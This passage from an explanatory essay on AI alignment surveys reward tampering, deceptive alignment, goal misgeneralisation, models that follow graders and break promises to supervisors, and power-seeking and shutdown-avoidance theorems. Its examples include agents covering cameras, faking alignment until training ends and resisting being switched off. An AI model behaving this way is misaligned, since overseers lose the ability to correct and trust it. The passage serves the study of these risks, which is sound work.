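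One response is to design the system to treat feedback as evidence about a fixed fact, namely what the designers want. The system cannot change that fact by changing the evidence, so it gains nothing from feedback it knows is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, its only incentive to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. It may still do this in ways that are unpleasant for the people involved, such as forceful interrogation. The designers also have to specify how feedback relates to what people want, and the system cannot check that specification against its data because it never directly observes what they want.

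Another response is to use the reward function that people *would* have chosen if the system had followed some harmless policy, such as going to the user and waiting. The system's actual behaviour cannot change that choice. But the system must be able to work out what people would have said, and it may ignore a real correction that they would not have made in the imagined case.

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) addresses the related danger that a system will change people to make them easier to satisfy. It proposes evaluating future outcomes by people's present values, so a plan to make everyone content with dirty floors would have to satisfy people who still want clean ones. The drawback is that people may also change their minds for good reasons, and this method would disregard those changes.

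### The argument that advanced agents will intervene

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that capable systems probably would not learn to pursue what a reward is meant to stand for, which is why these remedies may be needed. In their example, a device displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit all the agent's experience: the reward is the number on the device, or it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens, and its reward will then be 1 whatever the device displays.

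The argument has six premises.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as people do.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis its designers intended over the one about the physical signal.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little, whichever is true.
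5. If the agent has a wide enough range of actions, it can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, including control of its reward.
6. It will probably beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

The usual objection to the first premise is that an agent can model its reward without wanting it. A monk, for example, may study what causes pleasure without pursuing it. Cohen replies that sufficiently advanced agents will have to test rival models of what leads to reinforcement, because otherwise they would fail at some tasks. This supports the claim that they will understand the reward process, but it leaves open whether they will want the reward, which depends on what goals training produces.

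The second premise might not hold if designers made an agent averse to risk, because it could then be rational and still decline to experiment. Cohen and colleagues discuss risk aversion as one possible way to avoid the problem, along with imitating people, quantilisation, inferring goals from human behaviour and caring only about the near future, but they have concerns about all of these approaches.

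The third premise is probably the most open to dispute. People seem to have the kind of preference it rules out, since most parents want their children to be happy and would not settle for a convincing recording of that happiness. Designers might build something similar into an AI system. But the system could not learn this preference from reward data, because, as Cohen and colleagues put it, no observation can refute the hypothesis that the sending of the reward was what mattered. The preference would have to come from the system's design or from other data.

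Supervision can make the fourth premise false. If the designers would switch the agent off if they saw it holding paper in front of the camera, the agent stands to lose a lot by running the experiment under either hypothesis. This protection lasts only as long as they can detect the experiment.

The fifth premise fails for systems that can do very little, as Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes. For example, a cleaning robot without an arm cannot hold up a piece of paper, while an agent with internet access has far more options.

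The last premise depends heavily on the words "possible to win". A strong chess player can lose to a weak one who starts with enough extra pieces, and people who control the hardware start with a large advantage. Still, Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely as systems become more capable.

The six premises together imply only that the agent will intervene in its reward. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter go further and argue that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with human survival, because the agent could always use more energy to make continued reward slightly more certain, and people need some of that energy to live. This argument assumes that the agent keeps valuing tiny gains in certainty and that it cares about rewards far in the future, since an agent that cared only about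 the next hour would have little reason to seize power stations.

### Whether the fault lies in having an evaluator

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner thinks much of this trouble comes from a mistaken design. In essays from 2022, he considers systems in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. For example, designers who want diamonds might build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and try to make the actor seek high ratings. If they succeed, the actor's goal will be high ratings rather than diamonds, and some plans will get high ratings by fooling the grader.

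Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One wants to work hard, while the other wants to do whatever his mother would *rate* as working hard. They behave alike while they are young. As the second child gets cleverer, he studies how his mother forms her judgements and finds more ways to get a good rating without doing the work, while the first child has no reason to look for any.

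The argument holds even if the actor cannot tamper with the grader, for example because the grader is a hypothetical person whose verdict the actor calculates. Scoring plans with the present reward function does not help either, because the actor is looking for plans that this function overrates. A cleverer grader helps only if no plan the actor can devise would fool it. Turner points out that checking a plan, though often said to be easier than inventing one, need not be easier when the inventor has designed the plan to mislead the checker. He also notes that the problem seems to affect even simple goals. A sufficiently capable actor whose goal is to plant a flower could find a plan that a grader wrongly rates as excellent flower-planting.

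Turner concludes that designers should not build systems that maximise ratings or search all possible plans for the one with the highest score. He does not object to planning itself. For example, someone deciding how to spend an afternoon with a brother may think of five ideas and pick the one that sounds the most fun. That person uses a rating to choose, but isn't looking for the plan with the highest possible rating. If the goal is to have fun, discovering that a plan only *sounds* fun is a reason to drop it.

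Critics reply that the difference disappears inside a real planner. Many game-playing systems search for the plan that a learned value function rates highest. Such a system isn't designed to please a grader, but if its value function wrongly rates imitation stones above diamonds, the search will favour imitation stones. On this view, the search itself acts as an adversary by finding plans that the value function overrates, so any capable system that chooses plans this way needs a value function that is robust to its own search.

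Turner's defenders answer that the result depends on which plans the system considers. If it has learned from experience to generate plans for finding diamonds, it may never generate a plan to make imitations, even if it would rate such a plan highly. They compare this with choosing the best of 10,000 pictures from a network that generates faces. A flawed face detector will still pick a face, because nearly all the candidates are faces. But if a search can adjust every pixel freely, it may find coloured noise that the detector rates above any face. The critics reply that an inventive system will come up with things it has never seen, as Nikola Tesla did with electric motors, and that if a way to get more reward is obvious to people, it will be obvious to the system too.

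The experiments on planning with learned models partly support both sides. Liu and colleagues' maze planner did better with plans modelled on recorded behaviour than with plans it adjusted freely, as Turner's defenders would expect. But search made Chang and colleagues' program overestimate its prospects, although nobody had designed it to maximise a grader's ratings. Best-of-N selection can also go wrong even when every candidate comes from an ordinary language model. Restricting the search to familiar candidates therefore offers some protection, but less as the search widens or the system generates more novel candidates.

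Turner's distinction still matters when a system discovers that an estimate is wrong. A system that wants diamonds should correct the estimate, whereas one that wants high ratings has no reason to. But a planner may still leave the error in place even if its designers never mentioned ratings. *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* describes a planner that knows where its model differs from reality but carries on as before, because it uses that same model to judge whether to correct the model. Turner accepts that agents who value outcomes can be fooled, but claims that they will not look for ways to fool themselves. Nobody has yet shown how to train a highly capable system that reliably has this property.

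### Limiting how far ahead training looks

Tampering usually means giving up some reward now for more later, so a system that maximises only near-term reward has less reason to tamper. *Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence* applies this idea to BoMAI, a theoretical agent that shares a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI maximises only the rewards in the current episode, which ends before the operator leaves, so influence over the outside world cannot increase those rewards. However, a short horizon also discourages many useful actions whose benefits take time to appear.

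In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a method designed to avoid this drawback. They called it MONA, for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it:

*r*<sub>*t*</sub> + *r*<sub>*t*+1</sub> + *r*<sub>*t*+2</sub> + …

MONA gives it credit only for the immediate reward and for an overseer's approval, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later:

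*r*<sub>*t*</sub> + *a*<sub>*t*</sub>.

When the cleaning robot hangs a cloth over its lens, it earns nothing in that minute and 59 points afterwards. Ordinary training credits the action with all 59. Training with a short horizon gives it no credit, but gives none to the first minute of sweeping either, because the office still looks dirty. The overseer's approval distinguishes the two actions, because a person who knows that sweeping leads to clean floors will approve of it but has no such reason to approve of hanging up the cloth.

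The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests and then the code they checked, earning a reward if the code passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, the later reward did not count towards the tests, and the overseer judged them on their quality. In the second, a model handling loan applications could earn more reward by passing an applicant's nationality, in disguised form, to its own next step. The third was a small grid world in which a system earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole, although its designers wanted it to push in only one. A camera was supposed to stop it after the first box, but the system could block the camera's view with another. Ordinary training produced the unwanted strategy in each setting, and MONA prevented it without the overseer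 having to detect it.

MONA does not remove the incentive to fool the overseer with a single action, such as one very persuasive message. The overseer also has to judge each action by its expected results. If approval depended instead on how good the results later appeared, a successful trick would earn approval, and the original incentive would return. Because MONA rewards only the long-term strategies whose value the overseer can recognise, it may miss some that are better than any the overseer understands.

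The tasks with language models had only two steps, so it was clear where one action ended and the next began. For an agent that works for hours, the designers have to decide what counts as a step. If each command is a step, the overseer has to judge thousands of small actions, many of which mean little by themselves. But if a step lasts a whole afternoon, the agent can cover the camera, collect the reward and uncover the camera before the step ends.

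## Goals that a system acquires in training

MONA changes which actions training rewards, but designers do not directly choose what the trained system will pursue. Even a reward that scores every outcome correctly does not determine what that will be. Suppose designers want a robot to reach doors, so they train it in mazes and give it a point whenever it reaches one. Every door in the training mazes is red. A robot that seeks doors and a robot that seeks red things will take the same routes and earn the same points in these mazes, but they will behave differently in a building with blue doors and red fire extinguishers.

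Hubinger and colleagues, who use a similar maze, separate two objectives. The *base objective* is whatever the training procedure scores, which is the specified objective *R*. The *mesa-objective* belongs to a learned optimiser, meaning a trained network that itself searches for whatever scores high on some objective. It corresponds to *R̂*. Training picks the network's parameters *θ*, and the network then picks a policy π<sub>*θ*</sub>:

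*θ*\* = arg max<sub>*θ*</sub> E[ *R*(π<sub>*θ*</sub>) ], where π<sub>*θ*</sub> = arg max<sub>π</sub> E[ *R̂*(π | *θ*) ].

The training procedure compares networks by how well their policies score on *R*, but it never compares *R̂* with *R*. Once training stops, *R* no longer affects what the network does, so in a new building *R̂* determines where the robot goes.

### When training favours a learned optimiser

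The second equation assumes that the network runs a search. The Sokoban and chess networks give some evidence that training can produce search, but they don't show how often it will. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues give theoretical reasons why training might or might not produce it.

Their main reason is variety. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates still in play. Suppose training can supply *P* bits in total, and the environment contains *N* kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Training can tune the network's behaviour for each situation separately, which divides the bits *N* ways. It can also spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a search that supplies *x* bits in whatever situation comes up. Each situation then receives

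(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits. For illustration, let *P* be 10,000 and let a search of *x* bits cost *x*² bits to build.

| Kinds of situation | Best size of search (bits) | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Search is hardly worth building for ten kinds of situation, but for 1,000 it is worth the whole budget. The model, which Hubinger and his co-authors call a toy model, assumes that the situations have nothing in common. This exaggerates the advantage of search, because one good habit may work in many situations.

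Pressure for compact solutions also favours search. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a general method for solving mazes, so a training procedure that favours short programs might produce the general method even if it used only one maze. Learning to predict people may also help, since people plan and a network could reuse what it has learned about planning. Memory makes search easier because the network can store intermediate results, as the Sokoban network does between moves.

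Other conditions make a system less likely to learn search. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, so a system trained on it doesn't need anything more complex. Gradient descent moves in small steps that each have to improve the score, and a half-built search algorithm may not improve it at all. A penalty on computing time favours ready-made rules over search. Designers could also train many narrow systems instead of one general system, or supply the search in ordinary software so that the network gains less by learning its own. Leela casts some doubt on that last proposal, since its network learned to look ahead although the full program already had search software.

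Developers of language models have mostly done the opposite. They train one system on an enormous range of tasks and on text written by people who plan, and they let it write down its reasoning, which serves as a memory. By this account, those conditions favour learned search, but the account includes no estimate of how much search to expect.

### How the objectives can match and then part

Hubinger and colleagues use cleaning robots to illustrate why a learned objective can agree with *R* throughout training. One robot's goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. It cleans well until it gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. Another robot's goal is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the floor is the easiest place to find dust, but in a new office the robot may vacuum up the soil in a potted plant. A network may also be unable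 to represent *R* exactly, so that it can at best learn an approximation.

The strangest robot's goal is for as little stuff as possible to exist. It keeps the floor clean only because its world model wrongly treats dirt as ceasing to exist once swept up. Correcting that error would end its good behaviour, whereas correcting the model of the robot that misjudged its brush cured the problem.

Training may settle on a substitute like these because a substitute is often easier to use than *R*. A child who dislikes pain avoids stubbing toes without having to work out, as a child who cared only about spreading genes would, that a stubbed toe very slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later. Similarly, a network that pursues *R* may have to model how everything it does affects *R*, while a network with a good substitute can use that computation to plan better. Hubinger and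 colleagues therefore expect that a network might first become competent at pursuing substitutes and only later, if at all, pursue *R*.

Another argument is that many more objectives fit the training data than generalise correctly, so a system is more likely to learn a wrong one. The number of objectives alone doesn't establish this, because training procedures favour some objectives over others, and the intended one might be among the simplest that fit.

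### Deceptive alignment

Information about *R* can change what a network pursues, or it can become part of the network's world model while the network goes on pursuing something else. In the second case, the network might score well on *R* because it predicts that training would otherwise change its goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*.

In their example, a robot moves on a grid of nine squares. *R* rewards reaching corner A, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five runs, and training can change it only after the first two. If it heads for B on the first run, training replaces its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs and B on the rest, it reaches B three times. A robot that understands all this will go to A until training is over.

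The example presupposes three things:

1. The system's goal covers what happens after training has changed its parameters, not just the current run.
2. The system can model the fact that training is selecting it, and what training selects for.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end.

Without the first, the robot would have no reason to give up B now for the sake of later runs. Without the second, it wouldn't know that going to B has a downside. Without the third, it would gain nothing by waiting. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe the necessary abilities as planning over long periods and *situational awareness*, a system's ability to apply general knowledge to its own circumstances, such as how its developers train and test models.

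The reflex robot has none of these abilities. A planner that looks one hour ahead might understand its training in detail and still fail the first condition. It's unclear what kind of training would produce goals that extend beyond the current task, although training on tasks with lasting consequences is an obvious candidate.

Once a system behaves perfectly for this reason, training has little left to correct, so the wrong goal can persist. The right goal would be equally stable. Much therefore depends on which goal a system has by the time it understands its training well enough to act on that understanding.

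### Keys, coins and cheese

The first experiments on learned goals used much simpler systems. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on video games and then changed the games slightly (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). They looked for goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent but pursues something other than the reward, and did not count agents that simply got stuck.

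In one game, the agent explores a maze that contains keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up a key and earns a reward, while keys alone earn nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so a good player picked up every key it could find. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

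In CoinRun, the agent avoids obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. In a maze game, the reward in training was a yellow line. When the agent then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. It is hard to call that choice a mistake, since nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

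An observer could also describe the CoinRun agent's goal as reaching the tall wall beside the coin. The researchers tested this by making the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it each time. Yet its critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to standing just before the wall. The policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. A planner that used this critic to evaluate its options would presumably have stopped at the wall.

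Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate learned optimisers, and that goal misgeneralisation can happen without them. The agents may have had only a well-trained tendency to run to the right.

Putting the coin in a random place in just two per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Whether such a small share is enough depends on how close training comes to the best possible score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about levels in which pursuing the substitute goal can lower the true reward by more than *C*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *α* be the share of such levels in training and *β* their share in use, and suppose that the substitute and true goals agree in all other levels. Suppose also that training accepts any policy whose average score is within *ε* of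 the best. If *α* is no larger than *ε*, then some acceptable policy pursues the substitute perfectly and, in use, scores more than *βC* below the best possible average.

Suppose 1 per cent of levels separate the two goals in training and 90 per cent do in use, and training accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best. If *C* is 0.5, an acceptable policy can lose more than 0.45. The theorem shows only that training could accept such a policy. Training in CoinRun seems to have done better than this worst case.

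Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training an agent on the levels where it has the most regret, which is the gap between its score and the best possible score on that level. If a mouse always runs to the corner where the cheese used to be, an adversary that picks high-regret levels will move the cheese. If a policy's worst-case regret is within *ε* of the smallest achievable, its score is then within *ε* of the best score on any mixture of the available levels. In experiments with small mazes, existing versions of this method were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced the wrong goal.

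The guarantee holds only if the designers can build the levels that separate the goals and *R* is correct in those levels. Both conditions are harder to meet when *R* is complicated. If describing *R* takes 20 bits, about a million objectives have shorter descriptions; if it takes 40 bits, about a trillion do. One well-chosen level can rule out many of them at once, but the designers would still have to know when they had ruled out enough.

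### The same ambiguity in language models

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes a version of CoinRun for language models that uses school maths. The researchers trained models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A, so every reward was accurate. On 135 new questions with the options shuffled, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94 per cent of the time and got 31 per cent right, while a copy trained on shuffled options chose A 26 per cent of the time and got 82 per cent right.

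The models could often still do the maths. Another language model judged that in 66 per cent of cases, Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning supported the correct answer but its final choice was wrong. A stricter check, based only on the last number in the reasoning, gave 19 per cent. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept answering correctly after the same training, but size alone doesn't explain how much accuracy a model lost, since Llama 3.1-8B lost more than some smaller models.

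Mishra and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a choice between a harmful act and honest work. It chose the harmful act 84 per cent of the time when that was option A, and never when it was option B. The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. After 200 further training steps with shuffled options, two of the three copies of the model still chose A on about 84 per cent of general-knowledge questions. This habit is barely a goal, because nothing suggests that the models planned to bring anything about, but it shows that a pattern learned on a narrow set of tasks can persist elsewhere after it has been corrected on those tasks.

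A model's earlier training may determine behaviour that the reward leaves open. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model to answer as one of two characters, with about equal probability, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions labelled A. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on these questions but fell from 40 per cent to zero on questions labelled B, although the questions differed only in their labels.

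The model could still answer. Reinforcement learning had made Alice more likely to appear because Alice earned more reward, and this made Alice's refusals more likely too. In a simplified mathematical version, the weight of every character that earns less than the maximum reward falls to zero. If several characters tie for the maximum, the ratio between their weights shifts further towards whichever began with more weight. Barzdukas and colleagues describe their set-up as artificial and offer it as proof that such failures can exist. It doesn't show that ordinary models contain anything as distinct as Alice and Bob.

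### What planning adds to a wrong goal

A wrong habit does damage when something triggers it, but a planner with a wrong goal can also look for opportunities to pursue it. If the robot that learned to clear small dark things off the floor acts by reflex, it throws away a memory stick when it finds one. A version that plans, with the goal of disposing of small dark things, can use anything in its world model about where people keep them. It might empty pencil pots and open drawers, although training never rewarded it for doing so.

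Improving the world model makes this worse. Suppose emptying a closed drawer takes ten steps, and the robot predicts each step correctly 80 per cent of the time. The whole plan then works about 11 per cent of the time. If a better model predicts each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, the plan works about 90 per cent of the time. Ngo and colleagues point out that a better model of how the world responds reduces ordinary incompetence, but also makes a planner with a biased learned reward model more competent at reaching the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues similarly argue that an incompetent agent can cause accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

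A system might learn good goals alongside bad ones, and the good goals could keep it from acting on the bad ones. Ngo and colleagues consider a system that has learned to value both honesty and making money. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, and it can invent many ways to make money, some of them will probably be honest by its standard and dishonest by ours. This is the familiar problem of search on an imperfect measure, except that the measure is inside the system and its designers may never have seen it.

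Planning does not always widen the gap. If the robot's goal were to keep floors clean, it would not throw away the memory stick, because the same foresight would let it predict that nobody would consider that cleaning.

### Whether trained systems seek reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument about agents that intervene in their reward assumes that such agents will want it. Turner argued in 2022 that this is usually a mistake, because reward is what shapes a policy during training and need not be what the trained policy seeks. The point is clearest for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In the simplest of them, after the network takes action *a* in state *s* and earns reward *r*, training changes its parameters by

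Δ*θ* = *η* *r* ∇<sub>*θ*</sub> log π<sub>*θ*</sub>(*a* | *s*),

where *η* sets the size of the step. The reward controls how strongly training reinforces the action. The network may never receive *r* as an input, and nothing in the formula requires it to represent reward at all.

Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button when the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever computation led the robot to do this, which at that stage probably concerns rubbish and bins. Later the robot may learn that the button causes the reinforcement. It could then press the button itself, but it has never acted for the sake of the button. If it already cares about tidying, it may also avoid the button to protect that goal from further training.

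Turner argues that selecting systems for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that reliably comes with reward. If the robot earns a point only when rubbish reaches the bin, training favours a robot that wants rubbish in bins as much as one that wants points. Theorems that guarantee convergence on the best-rewarded policy don't settle the matter, because they typically assume that the agent tries everything, and a sensible agent would not, for example, try every drug to find out how rewarding it is.

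Turner later restricted the claim to policy-gradient training without a built-in world model. He accepts that a planner such as AIXI would seek reward. Critics think the restriction excludes the most important cases, since capable systems are likely to predict the reward of different plans and choose the plan with the highest, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero does.

They also doubt that policy-gradient training is enough to keep a system from following reward. A simple network trained this way learns to pull the left of two levers because that lever gives reward. If the designers stop training and swap the levers, it keeps pulling the left one. Suppose instead that a network with a memory receives its past rewards as input and is trained by the same method while the levers swap from time to time. With its parameters frozen, it will try the wrong lever a few times after a swap and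 then change over. The training method does no planning, but it has produced a network that follows the reward.

This is a strong reply to any claim that the training method alone settles the question, but it leaves open what the second network would do if it were given a false report of reward. As with the red doors, the training is ambiguous, because the report and the reward always occurred together.

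Broad training may help resolve the ambiguity in favour of reward. Red doors might predict reward in one set of mazes and rubbish bins in another, but convincing the supervisor, or raising the number the supervisor records, can predict it everywhere. Ngo and colleagues expect policies to learn the goals that correlate with reward most consistently, which would favour goals of this kind. Turner has since acknowledged that a language model can have thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins, because its training text discusses reward, and that reinforcement learning might then strengthen them. He now treats this as a question for experiments.

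The most direct experiment so far changes what a model believes about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents that reversed the two. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that they needed to finish a coding task.

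| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before it read any documents, the late version broke its promise nearly as often as it did in the 87 per cent condition. Its behaviour changed much more when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though those documents also said that the leadership preferred a finished task. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

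Højmark and colleagues ran the same comparison with harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of the others against each other, the balance changed much less. The trend towards the grader was clear in some kinds of task and uncertain in others. The grader's preferences shifted the choices of an open model that had learned to cheat on tests by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second open model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

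These results are good evidence against the view that reinforcement learning leaves a language model indifferent to what earns reward, but weaker evidence about the model's ultimate goals. As the researchers say, their measure can't distinguish a model whose ultimate goal is the grader's approval from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

More varied training may not remove this tendency, although it removed much of the CoinRun agent's tendency to run right. An agent that only runs to the right does badly when the coin is moved, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score well wherever the designers put the coin. No training task will therefore penalise the model as long as the grader does the scoring.

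Reinforcement learning also seems to encourage models to exploit flawed tasks in general. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after training for reasoning. Averaged across the models, this training raised the rate of exploits in all but one of the evaluations. The later models also wrote more about how to exploit the tasks, but the earlier models may have reasoned the same way without writing it down.

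### The comparison with evolution

Hubinger and colleagues compare a learned optimiser with a person who decides not to have children, although evolution selected that person's ancestors for leaving descendants. Turner uses the same comparison to argue that selecting a system for reward doesn't necessarily make it pursue reward. Neither use of the comparison is very reassuring for designers, because a system that doesn't pursue reward may not pursue what they intended either.

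The pattern in human evolution resembles the one in CoinRun. Wanting food, sex and company led people to have descendants while their surroundings stayed much the same. Contraception then let people satisfy their desire for sex without having children. Ngo and colleagues add that people evolved to seek approval from those around them and now seek it from strangers on the other side of the world. A goal can therefore keep its content while its scope grows far beyond the conditions in which it was selected.

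Hubinger and colleagues warn that the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny, and they identify two differences. Early humans could not discover genes, so to want more copies of them they would have needed an inborn idea of DNA, which evolution would have had to build from nothing. A language model learns from text about its training, its designers and what they hope for, so it can represent the intended goal much more easily. That text also covers graders, which makes reward-seeking and deceptive alignment easier too.

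Evolution also differs from gradient descent in what it acts on. It selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly and has far too little space to list what to do in every situation. That favours compact solutions such as search. Gradient descent sets each parameter of a network directly, so it has more room for a large collection of habits. This difference alone would make evolution more likely than gradient descent to produce an optimiser with its own goal.

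Training also differs from evolution because it has designers, who can test a system and correct it. Engineers can add a few levels with the coin in a different place, whereas nobody tested early humans in a world with contraceptives and then adjusted their desires. Engineers can also keep training a model until its behaviour changes, while natural selection cannot correct a person during their life. However, the models that went on choosing option A show that further training may not change the behaviour everywhere.

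Another objection is that training should be compared with learning during a person's lifetime rather than with evolution. People learn much of what they value during their lives, partly through the brain's reward system, and that process resembles reinforcement learning more closely than natural selection does. Turner's evidence comes largely from this kind of learning. Most people who love their dogs would not trade them for a device that directly stimulated the brain's reward circuits. But some people become addicted to drugs, so such learning can produce reward-seeking as well as attachment to the things associated with reward.

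It's also unclear how badly evolution's "objective" has fared. More than eight billion people are alive, and by that measure human goals have served reproduction extremely well so far, though birth rates have fallen in much of the world. But most of this population came from people who couldn't easily separate sex from reproduction, so its size is little evidence that learned substitutes are still good enough once a system can get what it wants without producing what it was selected for.

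## Subgoals that planning produces

A planner works out the steps to its goal itself, whether that goal comes from its designers or from training. If the cleaning robot has to get into a locked office, its search may return a plan that starts with taking a key card from somebody's desk, even though its designers never asked it to collect key cards. Getting the key card is an instrumental subgoal, which is something a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal.

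Some subgoals help with so many goals that nearly any capable planner might adopt them. Steve Omohundro argued this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea, now called instrumental convergence, in 2012. The usual examples are staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. A robot that is switched off cannot clean floors, play chess or look for a cure for cancer, and more computing power would help with all three. The argument doesn't assume that machines have human instincts, though sceptics have objected that it does. A floor-cleaning robot would avoid being switched off only because it could not clean floors while off.

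### Why most reward functions favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn the idea into a theorem. They define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve goals from there. Let *V*\*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, *γ*) be the most reward the agent can expect from state *s* onwards under the reward function *R*, with later rewards discounted by *γ*. Power is then an average over some distribution *D* of reward functions:

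POWER<sub>*D*</sub>(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E<sub>*R*∼*D*</sub>[ *V*\*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*) ].

Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for where the agent already is, which it can't affect, and the factor in front converts a total into an amount per step.

A cut-down version of their main example has four states. The cleaning robot starts in a corridor, where it can let its owners switch it off for good or enter an office and arrive at a desk. It can then stay at the desk or move to the window and stay there, but it can't return to the corridor. Suppose each state's reward is a separate random number between 0 and 1. A robot that is off has only one future, with an average reward of 0.5 per step, so its power is 1/2. A robot at the desk can settle in whichever of two places has the higher reward. The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3.

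Assigning the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to the three end states in every possible order shows what "most reward functions" means. The robot's goal is to maximise its long-run average reward.

| Off | Desk | Window | Best place to end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Desk |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Window |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Desk |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Window |

Four of the six orders favour staying on. The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function favours "off", exchanging its rewards for "off" and "desk" produces one that favours the office. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour the office as favour "off". Here more favour the office, because the window is an extra option. With 99 places to settle instead of two, 99 per cent of the orders would favour staying on.

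The tendency depends on foresight. A robot that counts only the reward on its next step compares "off" with "desk", and each ranks higher in three of the six orders.

Power also depends on what the agent knows. Turner and colleagues point out that some choice of lottery ticket would make you rich, yet it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. They give a second definition, which counts only the policies an agent can find. In their example there are five end states, but reaching either of two of them takes one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts blindly averages 0.5. One that knows how to reach the three easy states averages 0.75, and one that knows how to reach all five averages 0.83. A better world model increases power in this sense even if nothing in the world changes.

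More power isn't always worth having. In another example, an agent can go straight to a place that leads to two end states, or to one that leads to those two and one more. The second place gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is only a detour for two thirds of reward functions.

The theorem covers exactly optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent observes completely. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the results about power to nearly optimal policies. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They write that their results do not show that superintelligent systems will seek power.

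### What helps a goal and what agents pursue

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence moves from the claim that certain means would help with many goals to the claim that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this step needs a defence of its own. He distinguishes three claims:

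1. *Goal Realization*: some things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals.
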